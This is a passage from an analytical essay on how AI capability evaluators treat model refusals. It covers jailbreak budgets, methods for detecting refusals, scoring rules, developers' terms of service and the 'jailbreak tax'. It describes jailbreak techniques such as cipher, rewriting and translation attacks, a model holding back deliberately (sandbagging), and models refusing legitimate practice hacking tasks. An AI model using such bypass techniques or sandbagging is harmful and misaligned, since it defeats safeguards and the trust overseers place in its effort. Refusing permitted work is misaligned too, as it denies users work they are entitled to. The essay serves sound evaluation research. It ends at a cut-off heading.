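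A test can also find no working jailbreaks when many exist. If none of 1,000 random candidates works, the usual 95% upper confidence limit on the share that would work is about 0.4%. FAR.AI's techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so a share of 0.4% would mean several hundred thousand working jailbreaks, if the sample is representative. Timm and colleagues accordingly treat finding none for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as evidence of greater robustness, but caution that it doesn't guarantee security.

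Supporters can reply that nobody has to decide about all attackers at once. CSIS wants dangerous capability evaluations to assess how much closer a model brings a particular actor to causing harm, and a circumvention budget tied to a specific type of attacker suits that purpose well. If an experienced professional fails after 120 hours, a developer has fairly good reason to think that a lone novice with a weekend would fail too. That helps the developer decide whether to give novices access to the model, even though the result is weak evidence about what a foreign intelligence service could do.

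I find this reply convincing only when the evaluator has accounted for help from other people.

A novice can use a jailbreak that an expert has already posted, and AISI's 10-minute success relied on such public knowledge. The budget for a novice should therefore include time to search for published jailbreaks. The number of attackers also matters. If one attacker of a given type has a 1% chance of success, a hundred of them working separately have about a 63% chance of at least one success, as with repeated tries.

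A result can also go out of date while the model stays the same. UK AISI lists newly discovered ways around safeguards among the outside developments that affect what a model can do for its users. In February 2026 it announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so work that once took experts' time may increasingly need only computing time. Evaluators would have to repeat the test as such methods spread, and budget for using them.

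The reply is weakest for the most capable attackers. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but may not match nation states, whose full abilities are secret. Evaluators therefore can't set a realistic budget for simulating an attack by a nation state. For that threat, a developer would do better to assume that its safeguards will fail and base its decision on tests with them switched off.

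## The case for leaving refusals in place

An evaluator can also record a refusal and move on to the next task. There are two arguments for doing this. The first is that the public uses the released product, so a refusal is a true outcome and belongs in the results. The second is that capability and safeguard strength are different quantities, and an evaluator who improvises a bypass in the middle of a capability test measures neither well. Someone who accepts only the second argument may still want people to attack the safeguards in a separate test.

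### The released product is what people use

Claude Fable 5 refused 117 times on Cybench, and an ordinary customer who tried those tasks in July 2026 would have met the same refusals. A regulator estimating how much harm such customers are likely to do with the product needs that result. An evaluator who bypasses the refusals with a technique few customers would find could overstate the risk.

Someone who counts refusals as outcomes is describing the product, not the model's underlying capability, so they can make this argument even if they believe Fable 5 can hack. Under all three positions, an evaluator must never report a refusal as inability. The positions differ on what the evaluator should do after recording the refusal.

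One difficulty for the as-deployed argument is that not all customers face the same restrictions. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* offers adjusted safeguards to users who qualify for its cyber or life sciences verification programmes, and OpenAI grants some partners exceptions to its rules. A score from an ordinary account therefore doesn't measure what a criminal could do after taking over a verified one.

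A bigger difficulty is that users can reword a refused request and try again. As-deployed performance includes what they obtain this way, so an evaluator who asks only once doesn't fully measure it.

### Two quantities in one score

If an evaluator gets past a model's refusals on a fraction *q* of the tasks, and the model solves a fraction *s* of the tasks it attempts, the overall success rate is *q* × *s*. A score of 20% could come from a model that attempts every task and solves a fifth of them, or from one that attempts a fifth and solves all of those. The first model has weak safeguards and modest skill, while the second could be far more dangerous once someone finds a better bypass.

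The evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by reporting *q* and *s* separately. But *s* would still cover only the tasks where the bypass worked, which may be easier than the rest, and *q* would still depend on who is attacking.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine what a figure like *q* means. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which has a definite value only once a threat model specifies what counts as success, which harmful goals are of interest, and what resources and information the attacker has. Comparing rates from different threat models is like comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

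Their main example is a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on one of Meta's Llama 2 models, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. But the first method counted as successful if any of 392 responses to a request succeeded, while the second had only one response per request. If a single response has a 1% chance of success, 392 independent responses give about a 98% chance of at least one success. The comparison therefore can't show which method is better.

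Repetition can be enough without any jailbreak. An earlier study had made 160 supposedly harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model, once each, and reported a success rate of 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests 50 times each and got at least one success on 83% of them. (The two studies used different judges and settings, so repetition may not explain the whole gap.)

Errors in judging success can also make two systems look different when they aren't. In another of their examples, two systems have the same true success rate of 50%, and an automated judge correctly classifies 80% of each system's responses. The judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

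These findings support the complaint that attack strength is arbitrary, at least when an evaluator improvises. Evaluators can address this by setting a circumvention budget tied to a named attacker, which supplies much of what Chouldechova and colleagues mean by a threat model. Leaving refusals in place doesn't remove this arbitrariness. If a model refuses a task on some runs and attempts it on others, an evaluator who allows fifty tries per task will find fewer tasks that the model always refuses than one who allows three.

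### Gray Swan's test of refusals

Anyone who wants to test safeguards separately needs a rule for what a model should refuse. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for attacks on websites. The paper, from the security company Gray Swan AI and Carnegie Mellon University, appeared at the machine learning conference ICML.

Jones and colleagues object that agents mostly decide whether to refuse from the wording of the request, including the target's address. As a result, agents refuse harmless work on practice systems and comply when a user falsely describes a real system as a practice one. They want an agent to first examine the target to work out what kind of system it is, then decide based on what it found and what the user said about their purpose.

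They sort targets into three categories:

- Red targets, which the agent should always refuse to attack, are systems in government, healthcare, the power grid and transport.
- Green targets, which it should always agree to attack, are obvious practice systems such as CTF servers.
- Yellow targets are everything else, and the decision depends on context.

Under this rule, all 117 of Fable 5's refusals on Cybench would be mistakes, because the tasks were CTFs. So an evaluator who counts a refusal as a true outcome shouldn't assume it is a good one. The rule settles only some cases, since most security work currently falls into the yellow category. Jones and colleagues also concede that an agent can't reliably verify that a user has permission to test a system, because users can forge documents.

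Their benchmark has 29 challenges, all in the four red domains. For 20 of these, the team built the vulnerable pages itself. In the benign condition, an agent gets a bare practice server, which shows whether it can find and exploit the flaw. The team then gives the same server a real organisation's address to see whether the agent refuses harmless work. In a more realistic condition, the flaw is in what looks like the organisation's website, and the instructions present the job as an authorised assessment. An adversarial version makes that site look like a practice system. The other nine challenges use live websites, where the agent may only look around and write a plan for testing them.

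Eight models did each challenge five times. Their refusal rates were:

| Model | Practice server with a real organisation's address | Realistic site, presented as authorised work | Live site, planning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 100% | 21% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% | 0% |
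| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 5% or less | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 5% or less | 0% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 5% or less | 4% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the task on every harmless practice server and on none of the realistic sites, the opposite of what it should do under the framework. The site and the instructions both changed between those conditions, so the comparison can't separate their effects. When Jones and colleagues asked the models afterwards why they had gone ahead, the most common reasons included the authorisation and limits in the instructions, but such explanations are weak evidence of what caused the behaviour.

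Failure to recognise a real website doesn't explain most of the compliance. When asked about the live sites after a first look, the models identified them as real in 44% to 98% of cases, depending on the model, but nearly always carried on. No model recognised the disguised sites for what they were more than 15% of the time. Jones and colleagues wanted agents to examine their surroundings and then refuse, but this happened in only 18 of the 800 runs on realistic sites under their own addresses.

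The low refusal rates on live sites may be less worrying than they look, because writing a test plan isn't an attack. Jones and colleagues reply that a person could carry out the plan, or give it to a model that is less likely to refuse.

These results create a problem for the as-deployed argument. The same released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, has a refusal rate of 100% or 0% depending on how the evaluator sets up the task. An evaluator who leaves refusals in place still has to choose the wording and the setting, and that choice can decide the result.

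The framework also has a utility score, which multiplies a model's success rate on the practice servers by the share of tasks it didn't refuse. Nemotron Super 120B scored 2% because it was bad at the work, though it hardly ever refused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was good at the work but scored 0% because it always refused. The utility scores alone would make the two models look about the same, but Jones and colleagues also publish the separate figures, so a reader can tell them apart.

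Other researchers have built refusal tests on different principles. *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail* tests nine coding agents on 2,200 malicious requests that don't state their purpose, and reports that safety varied widely between the agents. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* proposes basing refusals on the content of the request. Because researchers don't agree on what a model should refuse, refusal rates from these tests can't be compared directly.

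### Bypasses that stop working, and bypasses that spread

A developer that learns of a bypass will usually try to block it, and then nobody can repeat the test on the released product. For example, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI found the six-hour jailbreak. But as-deployed results also go out of date when safeguards change. And if a model completed a cyber range after the bypass, that is still evidence of its underlying capability, and only the estimate of how much effort an attacker needs goes out of date.

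Evaluators who publish a working bypass could help attackers, and many people want such methods. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that Reddit had closed a forum with more than 229,000 users who were looking for ways around AI safety filters. This is a good reason to keep a bypass private, but not to avoid looking for one. Evaluators can publish the type of technique, the effort it took and the result, but leave out the prompts.

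### What the terms of service allow

Developers' rules give outside evaluators a more immediate reason to stop at a refusal. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", and violators may lose access. Anthropic forbids users to bypass its guardrails, for instance by jailbreaking, "without prior authorization from Anthropic", and may suspend or terminate their access. But it also tells users that being blocked isn't in itself a violation. An evaluator who runs a permitted task and records the refusal is therefore much safer than one who tries to get around it.

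Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) likewise forbids circumventing safety filters, though Google may make exceptions for scientific work. According to the policy's help page, attempts also count as violations, so an evaluator breaks the rules even if the jailbreak fails.

These rules deter some researchers. Longpre, Yong and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that some fear account suspension or legal reprisal for doing or publishing this work. In a talk of the same name, Longpre said that researchers had lost accounts at many companies, and that some also worry about their chances of being hired there. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, the leading companies' terms prevent researchers from jailbreaking ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to US national security.

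The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* summarises two voluntary commitments that Longpre and colleagues want developers to make. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from legal action if they follow established practices for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would stop companies from closing these researchers' accounts. Both would cover research that produces outputs the terms of service currently prohibit. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbour.

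Some legal protection for AI researchers now exists. In January, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that pay people to find security flaws, announced a safe harbour for AI research. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported that companies adopting it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research and to support researchers if third parties do. Those promises are about lawsuits, so an evaluator would still need to check whether a company could close their account. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that this doesn't necessarily cover all AI research.

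A developer that welcomes security research may still not permit capability tests. Under Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, researchers should do no more than is needed to prove that a vulnerability exists. If the same limit applied to jailbreaks, an evaluator would have to stop as soon as the model complied, before finding out whether it could finish a hacking task.

A developer's terms of service are a good reason for an evaluator to ask permission before bypassing refusals. They don't make a refusal more informative, because criminals won't follow them. And if only developers can give permission, they also decide who gets to test their safeguards.

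### Theft, open release and next month's bypass

The strongest objection to the as-deployed argument is that an evaluator can't learn from a refusal what would happen once the developer no longer controls the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines safeguards as measures that prevent an AI system from causing harm, and uses "security" for the protection of the system itself, including its weights, against theft. A product could refuse every dangerous request even if its developer stored the weights carelessly or planned to release them openly.

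A new bypass would cause a similar problem even if the weights stayed secret. If a developer had only as-deployed scores when someone published a working jailbreak, it would have to decide whether to withdraw the product without knowing what the model can do, and might find out at the same time as the attackers.

Testing capability and safeguards separately still makes sense despite this objection. An evaluator can measure capability with the safeguards off, then have a red team attack the released version within a stated budget. The capability score still applies if the model is stolen or openly released, and the developer can use it to see in advance how much a future bypass would expose. This is a good plan for developers and for institutes like AISI, which can get the safeguards switched off.

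An outside evaluator with an ordinary account can test only the model's safeguards. If the model keeps refusing, they can ask permission to attempt a bypass and use any success as evidence of capability, even though the result also depends on the strength of the safeguards. Otherwise, they have to report the model's underlying capability as unknown.

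## How refusals are counted and how far they move the score

To report refusals separately from failures, an evaluator first has to identify the refusals. A test of a few models can produce thousands of exchanges, so most evaluators use the harness to detect them. Each detection method leads to different kinds of errors.

### Detecting a refusal

The simplest method is to search the model's answers for stock phrases, such as apologies, statements of inability and references to policy. This misses refusals that are worded unusually and flags some answers that aren't refusals. For example, the phrase list that Campbell and colleagues used on their cyber-defence conversations includes warnings that something is potentially malicious or could be misused, which a helpful answer about a suspicious file might also contain.

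Three of the researchers checked the list by labelling 200 responses. The list flagged 50% of the responses as refusals, the researchers flagged 35%, and their labels matched the list's on 80%. These figures imply that the list caught 65 of the 70 real refusals but also flagged 35 responses that weren't refusals.

Campbell and colleagues conclude that their refusal rates are upper bounds, but that may not be right. The list flagged half of the checked sample and only 12.2% of the full 2,390 conversations, so the sample wasn't typical. If the same error rates apply to the full set, about 102 of its 291 flagged conversations are false alarms. But the list missed 5 refusals among the 100 responses it didn't flag in the sample, which would mean about 105 missed refusals among the other 2,099 conversations. The two errors would nearly cancel out. (Five is a small number to extrapolate from, so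 the true rate could be higher or lower.)

In the Cybench study, Kassianik and colleagues counted a matching phrase as a refusal only if the model issued no command in the same turn. This avoids flagging an agent that voices a concern and then keeps working. But the harness ended the run when it detected a refusal, so a false alarm could still make a model fail a task it would have solved.

Harnesses can also look for the flag that a provider returns when its filter blocks a request. This doesn't depend on wording, but the harness has to distinguish a block from an ordinary technical fault. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran four models 100 times each against a deliberately vulnerable server. The software recorded almost any error from Anthropic's interface as a refusal, and an early draft of the paper reported a 42% refusal rate for Claude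 Sonnet 4. Erdem withdrew that figure after checking the logs and finding that all 91 recorded refusals were messages that Anthropic's servers were overloaded. The messages came back in about half a second, much faster than the model's real answers, and one interrupted a run after Claude had done four steps of the attack.

A third method is to have another model judge each answer. A judge can detect a refusal in any wording and may identify answers that are on topic but empty. It can also make errors that are hard to spot, particularly in fields where recognising a useless answer takes expertise. FAR.AI's automated graders, for example, missed a third of successful biology jailbreaks.

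Human reading is probably the most reliable method, but it is slow. Erdem's 400 runs produced more than 6,000 exchanges. Readers also disagree on some cases. The three who labelled Campbell's sample had an agreement score of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A reasonable compromise is to read every run that the harness flags and a random sample of the rest.

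All four methods have trouble with a model that does part of the task. Campbell and colleagues distinguish hard refusals, which offer nothing else, from soft refusals, which include an explanation or a suggestion to consult a professional. A third category, degraded assistance, covers generic advice that avoids usable detail. Their headline rate combines all three. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a much narrower definition, counting a response as a refusal only if the model clearly doesn't attempt the task. This includes responses that give only generic safety advice, but not half-hearted exploits.

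PentestEval splits a penetration test into stages and tests nine models on 12 vulnerable web systems. One of its results shows that a narrow definition of refusal can leave the cause of a low score unclear. Claude 3.7 scored best at finding possible weaknesses and at discarding those that didn't apply to the target, but only 11% of the exploits it wrote worked, which tied it with GPT-3.5 Turbo for last place. It may have been bad at writing exploits, or it may have held back without refusing. Its answers may also have been too short, because PentestEval limited them to 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while the lowest limit it reports for any other model is 4,096.

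Quiet low effort is even harder to detect, because the model never declines anything. In Erdem's study, a small open-weight model called qwen2.5-coder declared the attack finished too early in 52 of 100 runs and gave up within three steps in another 20. It probably misjudged its progress, but a model holding back on purpose could leave a similar log. An evaluator can look for deliberate low effort by comparing how many commands a model issues and how much compute it uses on dangerous tasks and on harmless tasks of similar difficulty.

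### Scoring the refused runs

Once the evaluator has a count of refusals, there are several ways to turn it into a score. If refusals count as failures, the score is again a product of two rates:

score = (1 − refusal rate) × success rate on attempted runs.

Suppose a model refuses in 20 of 100 runs and succeeds in 40 of the other 80. Its refusal rate is 20% and its success rate on attempted runs is 50%, so its score is 0.8 × 50% = 40%. If the evaluator excludes the refusals, the score is 50%. If the evaluator gets the model to attempt the 20 refused runs and it succeeds in 6, the score is 46%.

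Without a retest, the evaluator can't tell how many of the 20 refused runs would have succeeded, so the model's true success rate on these 100 runs could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. In general, with *N* runs, *R* refusals and *S* successes, the true rate lies between *S*/*N* and (*S* + *R*)/*N*, a range as wide as the refusal rate. Counting refusals as failures gives the bottom of the range, and METR's option of counting them as successes gives the top. The model's real ability could still be above 60% if it quietly made less effort than it could have on the runs it attempted.

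Excluding refused runs gives a figure inside the range by assuming that the model would do as well on them as on the others. In the example, that assumption implies 10 successes out of 20, but the retest found 6. Exclusion will overstate a model's capability whenever the refused tasks are harder than the attempted ones. It could also understate capability if the model refuses easy tasks that sound alarming.

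There is some reason to expect difficulty and refusal to go together. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, from the security company Irregular, rates requests on five properties:

- how much of an attack the model would carry out;
- how much harm the attack could do;
- how much expertise a correct answer would take;
- how much the answer would help a defender;
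- how often legitimate users make such requests.

The raters ignore what the user says about their purpose. In one pair of requests, the user wants a program to start automatically, on a Windows computer in one and on Cisco network equipment in the other. Irregular's experts rated the Cisco request as riskier and as work for an expert rather than an apprentice. A model that refused only the Cisco request would therefore also skip the harder task.

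Irregular designed the framework to help developers decide what their models should refuse, but an evaluator could use the same ratings to check a capability score. If experts rate every task for difficulty before the test, the evaluator can see afterwards whether the refused tasks were harder than the others. The ratings wouldn't be exact, since Irregular's experts disagreed, for instance, about whether one data-extraction task needed an apprentice or an experienced practitioner.

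Mistakes in detecting refusals matter more if the evaluator excludes refusals from the score. Suppose 7 of the 20 refusals in the example were really failed attempts, the same false-alarm rate as in Campbell's sample. The success rate on attempted runs would then be 40 out of 87, or 46%, and the top of the range would fall from 60% to 53%. If refusals count as failures, the score is 40% either way, as long as the harness doesn't cut runs short.

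The choice of rule can also reverse a ranking. Suppose an older model refuses only 2 of the same 100 runs and solves 44 of the other 98. If the evaluator counts refusals as failures, the older model leads the newer one 44% to 40%, and a chart of the two would show capability falling from one generation to the next. If the evaluator excludes refusals, the older model trails 44.9% to 50%.

Without a retest, the evaluator can't tell which of these models is more capable, because the older one's true score is between 44% and 46% and the newer one's is between 40% and 60%. The 6 extra successes from the retest raise the newer model's score to 46%, which the older model could match only by solving both of the runs it refused.

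### What published studies do

Yang and colleagues rerun a refused task with the same input and leave the refusal out of the capability score. This is better than dropping the run because every task stays in the test, including the hard ones. The method made little difference to their results, since they saw only 6 refusals in 648 runs (0.9%) of the two stages in which models write or repair exploits, and none in the other stages.

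But an average over nine models can hide a problem with one of them. Three of the six refusals came from Claude 3.7 at the exploit-writing stage. If the runs were spread evenly over the models, Claude 3.7 had 36 runs at that stage and refused in about 8% of them. Rerunning also works only if a model sometimes attempts the task. In July, an evaluator could not have gotten a Cybench score for Fable 5 by rerunning the benchmark.

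Kassianik and colleagues count refusals as failures in the Cybench score and publish the number of refusals beside it. The table below uses their counts to calculate the scores the other rules would have given.

| Model | Refused runs (of 117) | Refusals as failures | Refusals excluded | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 94.1% | 100% | 94.1–100% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 0 | 86.4% | 86.4% | 86.4% |
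| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 79.5% | 86.9% | 79.5–88.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 65.8% | 98.7% | 65.8–99.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 9.4% | 100% | 9.4–100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 | 0% | undefined | 0–100% |

The ranking of Luna and Terra, two of Sol's sister models, depends on how refusals are counted. Luna leads by almost 14 points if refusals count as failures, but Terra leads by almost 12 if the evaluator excludes them. Excluding refusals also gives GPT-5.5 and Sol the same perfect score, although GPT-5.5's score is based on 110 runs and Sol's on 11.

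GPT-5.5's perfect score may be misleading, because it means that every run the model failed was also counted as a refusal. The harness searched for statements of inability, so it might have counted a run as a refusal when the model tried the task, failed and then admitted it couldn't find the answer. Checking this would require reading the seven failed runs.

The later runs, done after the evaluators' account passed OpenAI's verification check, seem to offer a way to judge which rule was more accurate. Sol scored 87.2%, Terra 85.5% and Luna 72.6%, with any remaining refusals still counted as failures. Excluding refusals from the earlier runs had ranked the models in the same order but given each a score 13 or 14 points higher. Counting those refusals as failures had reversed the order.

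On the defensive benchmark, none of the three models had refused any tasks before verification, yet all three scored 12 to 14 points lower afterwards. Whatever caused that fall may also have lowered the later Cybench scores, so the refused tasks weren't necessarily harder. Luna's later score is below the bottom of its range in the table, which is possible because the range covers only what would have happened in the original runs.

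Excluding interrupted runs seems fair in Erdem's test, where a server overload cut short 39 of Claude's 100 runs. In each of the other 61, Claude broke into all three services on the target. The overload was unrelated to what Claude was attempting, and the target was the same every time, so 100% is a better estimate of Claude's reliability than 61%. It may be slightly too high, because longer runs were more exposed to the overload. Erdem's comparison of the models nevertheless counts the interrupted runs as failures, which puts Claude at 61%, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at 85%.

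### Why measured refusal rates differ

Published refusal rates in cybersecurity range from zero to 100%, partly because models and their filters differ. Campbell and colleagues report an average of 12.2% across three models from 2024, with rates from 6.6% for the open-weight Llama 3.3 to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these rates is close to those of Sol and Fable 5 on Cybench in 2026.

The refusal rate also depends on the mix of requests. In Campbell's data, models refused 43.8% of requests for help with hardening a system and 34.3% of those about malware, but none about analysing logs. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. These were different requests rather than rewordings of the same ones, so the vocabulary may not be the cause. Judging from the published rates, only about 120 of the 2,390 conversations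 contained such words.

The researchers tested how well different features of a request predict refusal, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier using a numerical summary of the whole request scored 0.83, while one using only alarming words and any statement of authorisation scored 0.57. An evaluator therefore can't expect to predict refusals by searching tasks for suspicious vocabulary.

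Statements of authorisation seem to have opposite effects in different studies. In Erdem's study, the instructions described the work as an authorised penetration test, and if the harness recorded a refusal in the first two steps, it restated the authorisation once. No refusal continued after that restatement in any of the 400 runs. In Campbell's data, requests that mentioned authorisation were refused more often (21.8%) than those that didn't (11.6%). The highest refusal rate in that study, 50%, was for requests with both alarming vocabulary and a statement of authorisation, but the published percentages suggest there were only about ten of these.

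Neither study isolates the effect of authorisation, so the two results don't really conflict. Erdem had no comparison group without the authorisation, so the models might have done the work anyway. Erdem's models were also older or smaller than those on Cybench. In Campbell's data, students may have mentioned authorisation mainly when their request sounded bad.

The rate fell to 13.7% when Campbell and colleagues removed the authorisation, but they tried this only on requests that models had already refused. Some of those requests might have succeeded on a second try without changes, as the refused tasks in PentestEval did. A better test would resend half of the refused requests unchanged.

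The paired requests in Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* are a cleaner comparison, since both ask the model to collect credentials from cloud storage and then delete the logs. Irregular attributes the different responses entirely to the stated purpose. One pair tried on three models doesn't provide a refusal rate, but it does show that changing only the opening of the instructions can cause the kind of swing that Jones and colleagues saw in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

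Studies can report different refusal rates for a model of the same name because they define refusal differently. GPT-4o refused 10.2% of Campbell's defensive requests, but only 1 of roughly 72 runs in which Yang and colleagues asked it to write or repair exploits. Writing exploits is more dangerous, so one would expect more refusals in Yang's runs. But Campbell counts vague answers and some harmless warnings as refusals, while Yang and colleagues exclude any response that looks like an attempt. The instructions also differed, so the definitions may not explain the whole gap.

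The last difference is what the evaluator counts. Campbell's 12.2% is a share of single exchanges, while the Cybench figures are shares of whole runs, which can each contain dozens of exchanges. A small chance of refusal at each step adds up over a long run, as small chances do over repeated jailbreak attempts. In Erdem's data, the mislabelled errors made up 8% of the calls to Claude but appeared in 42% of its runs.

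## Whether getting past a refusal changes the capability being measured

The way an evaluator gets past a refusal can distort the score in either direction. A jailbreak can make the model perform worse, so the score understates its capability. Fine-tuning can make the score overstate the original model's capability if the training that removes refusals also teaches the model some hacking or biology.

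### Measuring the jailbreak tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, define the loss as a fraction of what the model could do before:

jailbreak tax = (score before − score after) ÷ score before.

Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of tasks when it answers without a jailbreak and 60% under a jailbreak. The jailbreak tax, or relative drop in score, is 20 ÷ 80, or 25%. The 60% counts only runs where the jailbreak got an answer, so refusals don't affect it. If the jailbreak got answers on half of the tasks, refusals would lower the overall score from 80% to 40%, and the tax would lower it to 30%.

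When a model refuses a task, researchers have no score from before the bypass to compare with the score after it. They have solved this by measuring how much the bypass lowers scores on tasks the model is willing to do, or by using a model that refuses nothing.

In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested their suspicion that jailbreaks make models less capable. They had tried to reproduce a published claim that translating harmful requests into a rarely used language got past GPT-4's refusals 43% of the time, and found that the answers were mostly empty or incoherent. For the test, they applied 37 jailbreaks to 313 harmful requests and gave them to Dolphin, an open-weight model whose developer had trained away its refusals. They also applied the jailbreaks to 171 harmless exam questions and gave those to GPT-4o. Both models were already willing to answer,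 so a lower score had to come from reduced ability. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at getting safety-trained models to comply tended to produce the lowest scores.

The jailbreak with the highest compliance rate may therefore be a bad choice. A jailbreak that gets the model to attempt 95% of tasks but halves its ability preserves about 48% of its normal successes. One that gets the model to attempt only 70% of tasks but reduces its ability by 5% preserves about 67%.

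Souly and colleagues graded answers to harmful requests on how specific and convincing they were, which doesn't establish that they were correct. Nikolić and colleagues used questions with known answers, mainly school maths and multiple-choice biosecurity, and used instructions or fine-tuning to make models refuse them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded maths problems to mention things like bombs, so that the model's own safety training caused the refusals. They also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems Claude could solve in that form, to rule out odd wording as the cause of any loss in accuracy.

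The eight jailbreaks reduced accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to 92%. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, normally solved 93.9% of the grade-school maths problems. Its accuracy fell by 91%, to about 8%, under an attack in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the request. On Claude, attacks of this kind got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. Directly reversing the instruction or training that had caused the refusals reduced accuracy little or not at all, so the losses came from the jailbreaks and not from the refusal training.

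Souly and colleagues had ranked these rewriting attacks among the most effective. The difference in grading may explain the disagreement. A rewritten maths problem can lose a detail the answer depends on, but an answer to a slightly altered harmful request can still look specific and convincing.

Some jailbreaks stop a model from refusing but don't get it to attempt the task. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight types of attack on three small open-weight models. Translation attacks succeeded in 96.0% of cases when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but in only 2.7% when another model judged the content. For one of the models, the researchers read 50 of the answers and found that 31 just translated the request back into English. They hadn't checked their judge's accuracy against human labels, so the 2.7% is uncertain,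 but those 31 answers show that much of the gap is real. Free-text biology tests are more exposed to this problem than CTFs, which mostly avoid it because the model must find a hidden string to succeed.

### The tax on newer models and on agents

Newer models seem to lose much less on simple questions when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to Anthropic's models and tested them on five sets of harmless biology and science questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from people who had attacked Anthropic's safeguards. The researchers tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best score for each jailbreak, as a persistent attacker would.

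The table shows results for the least capable model and the most capable one, which ran at its maximum reasoning effort. The tax columns come from applying the formula to the published averages.

| Question set | Haiku 4.5, without → with jailbreak | Tax | Opus 4.6, without → with jailbreak | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 64.6% → 39.1% | 39% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 6% |
| Biosecurity knowledge | 82.2% → 55.1% | 33% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 2% |
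| Virology troubleshooting | 47.9% → 32.7% | 32% | 71.9% → 67.4% | 6% |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7% → 37.5% | 30% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 0% |
| DNA cloning problems | 57.6% → 39.7% | 31% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 25% |
| Average | | 33.1% | | 7.7% |

Most of Opus 4.6's average tax comes from the cloning problems, which are long and take several steps. Its average on the other four sets is only 3.5%.

Nikolić and colleagues found that larger Llama models lost about as much as smaller ones. The type of jailbreak may partly explain why the two studies differ. Of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues used, 19 put the request into a cipher, and the stronger Claude models could read ciphers that Haiku couldn't. A rewriting attack can remove information from the question before the model sees it, and a more capable model can't recover that information. The studies also calculated the tax differently.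 Zhu and colleagues included every question, while Nikolić and colleagues included only those that got an answer.

The strongest attack in the newer study, which was automated, got past Anthropic's biology classifier on 92–100% of a small set of harmful requests, depending on the model, and reduced performance on the question sets by less than 5%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a developer shouldn't rely on the jailbreak tax when arguing that a model is safe. This conclusion is somewhat more credible because the opposite one would have been more convenient for Anthropic.

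Jailbreaks lowered scores more in a preliminary experiment with an agent. Zhu and colleagues gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to a research agent built on a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Nine jailbreaks caused an average relative reduction of 40.0%, which implies a score of about 35%, and the reductions for individual jailbreaks ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%. The same model had lost only 8–15% on the question sets. Even the automated attack lowered the score much more than it had on those sets, apparently because its text interfered with the agent's instructions.

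A better-prepared attacker might lose less than 40%, since the team had adapted jailbreaks written for single questions. But the loss could also be larger, because the agents using ciphers kept slipping back into plain text. A real monitor would have noticed this, and working in cipher throughout might have been harder.

Small losses could easily add up over a long task. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of getting each step of a 32-step attack right and can't recover from a mistake. It will finish about 72% of the time. If a jailbreak lowers the chance at each step to 97%, the model will finish only about 38% of the time, so a loss of two percentage points per step cuts the completion rate almost in half. Real agents can often correct their mistakes, which would reduce the effect.

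Most cyber evaluations use agents, so these results matter more for them than the low figures for single questions. But neither Zhu nor Nikolić tested hacking tasks, so their studies provide no figure for correcting the score of a model that was jailbroken before running on a cyber range. An evaluator would need to measure how much that particular jailbreak lowers that model's performance.

### When the bypass retrains the model

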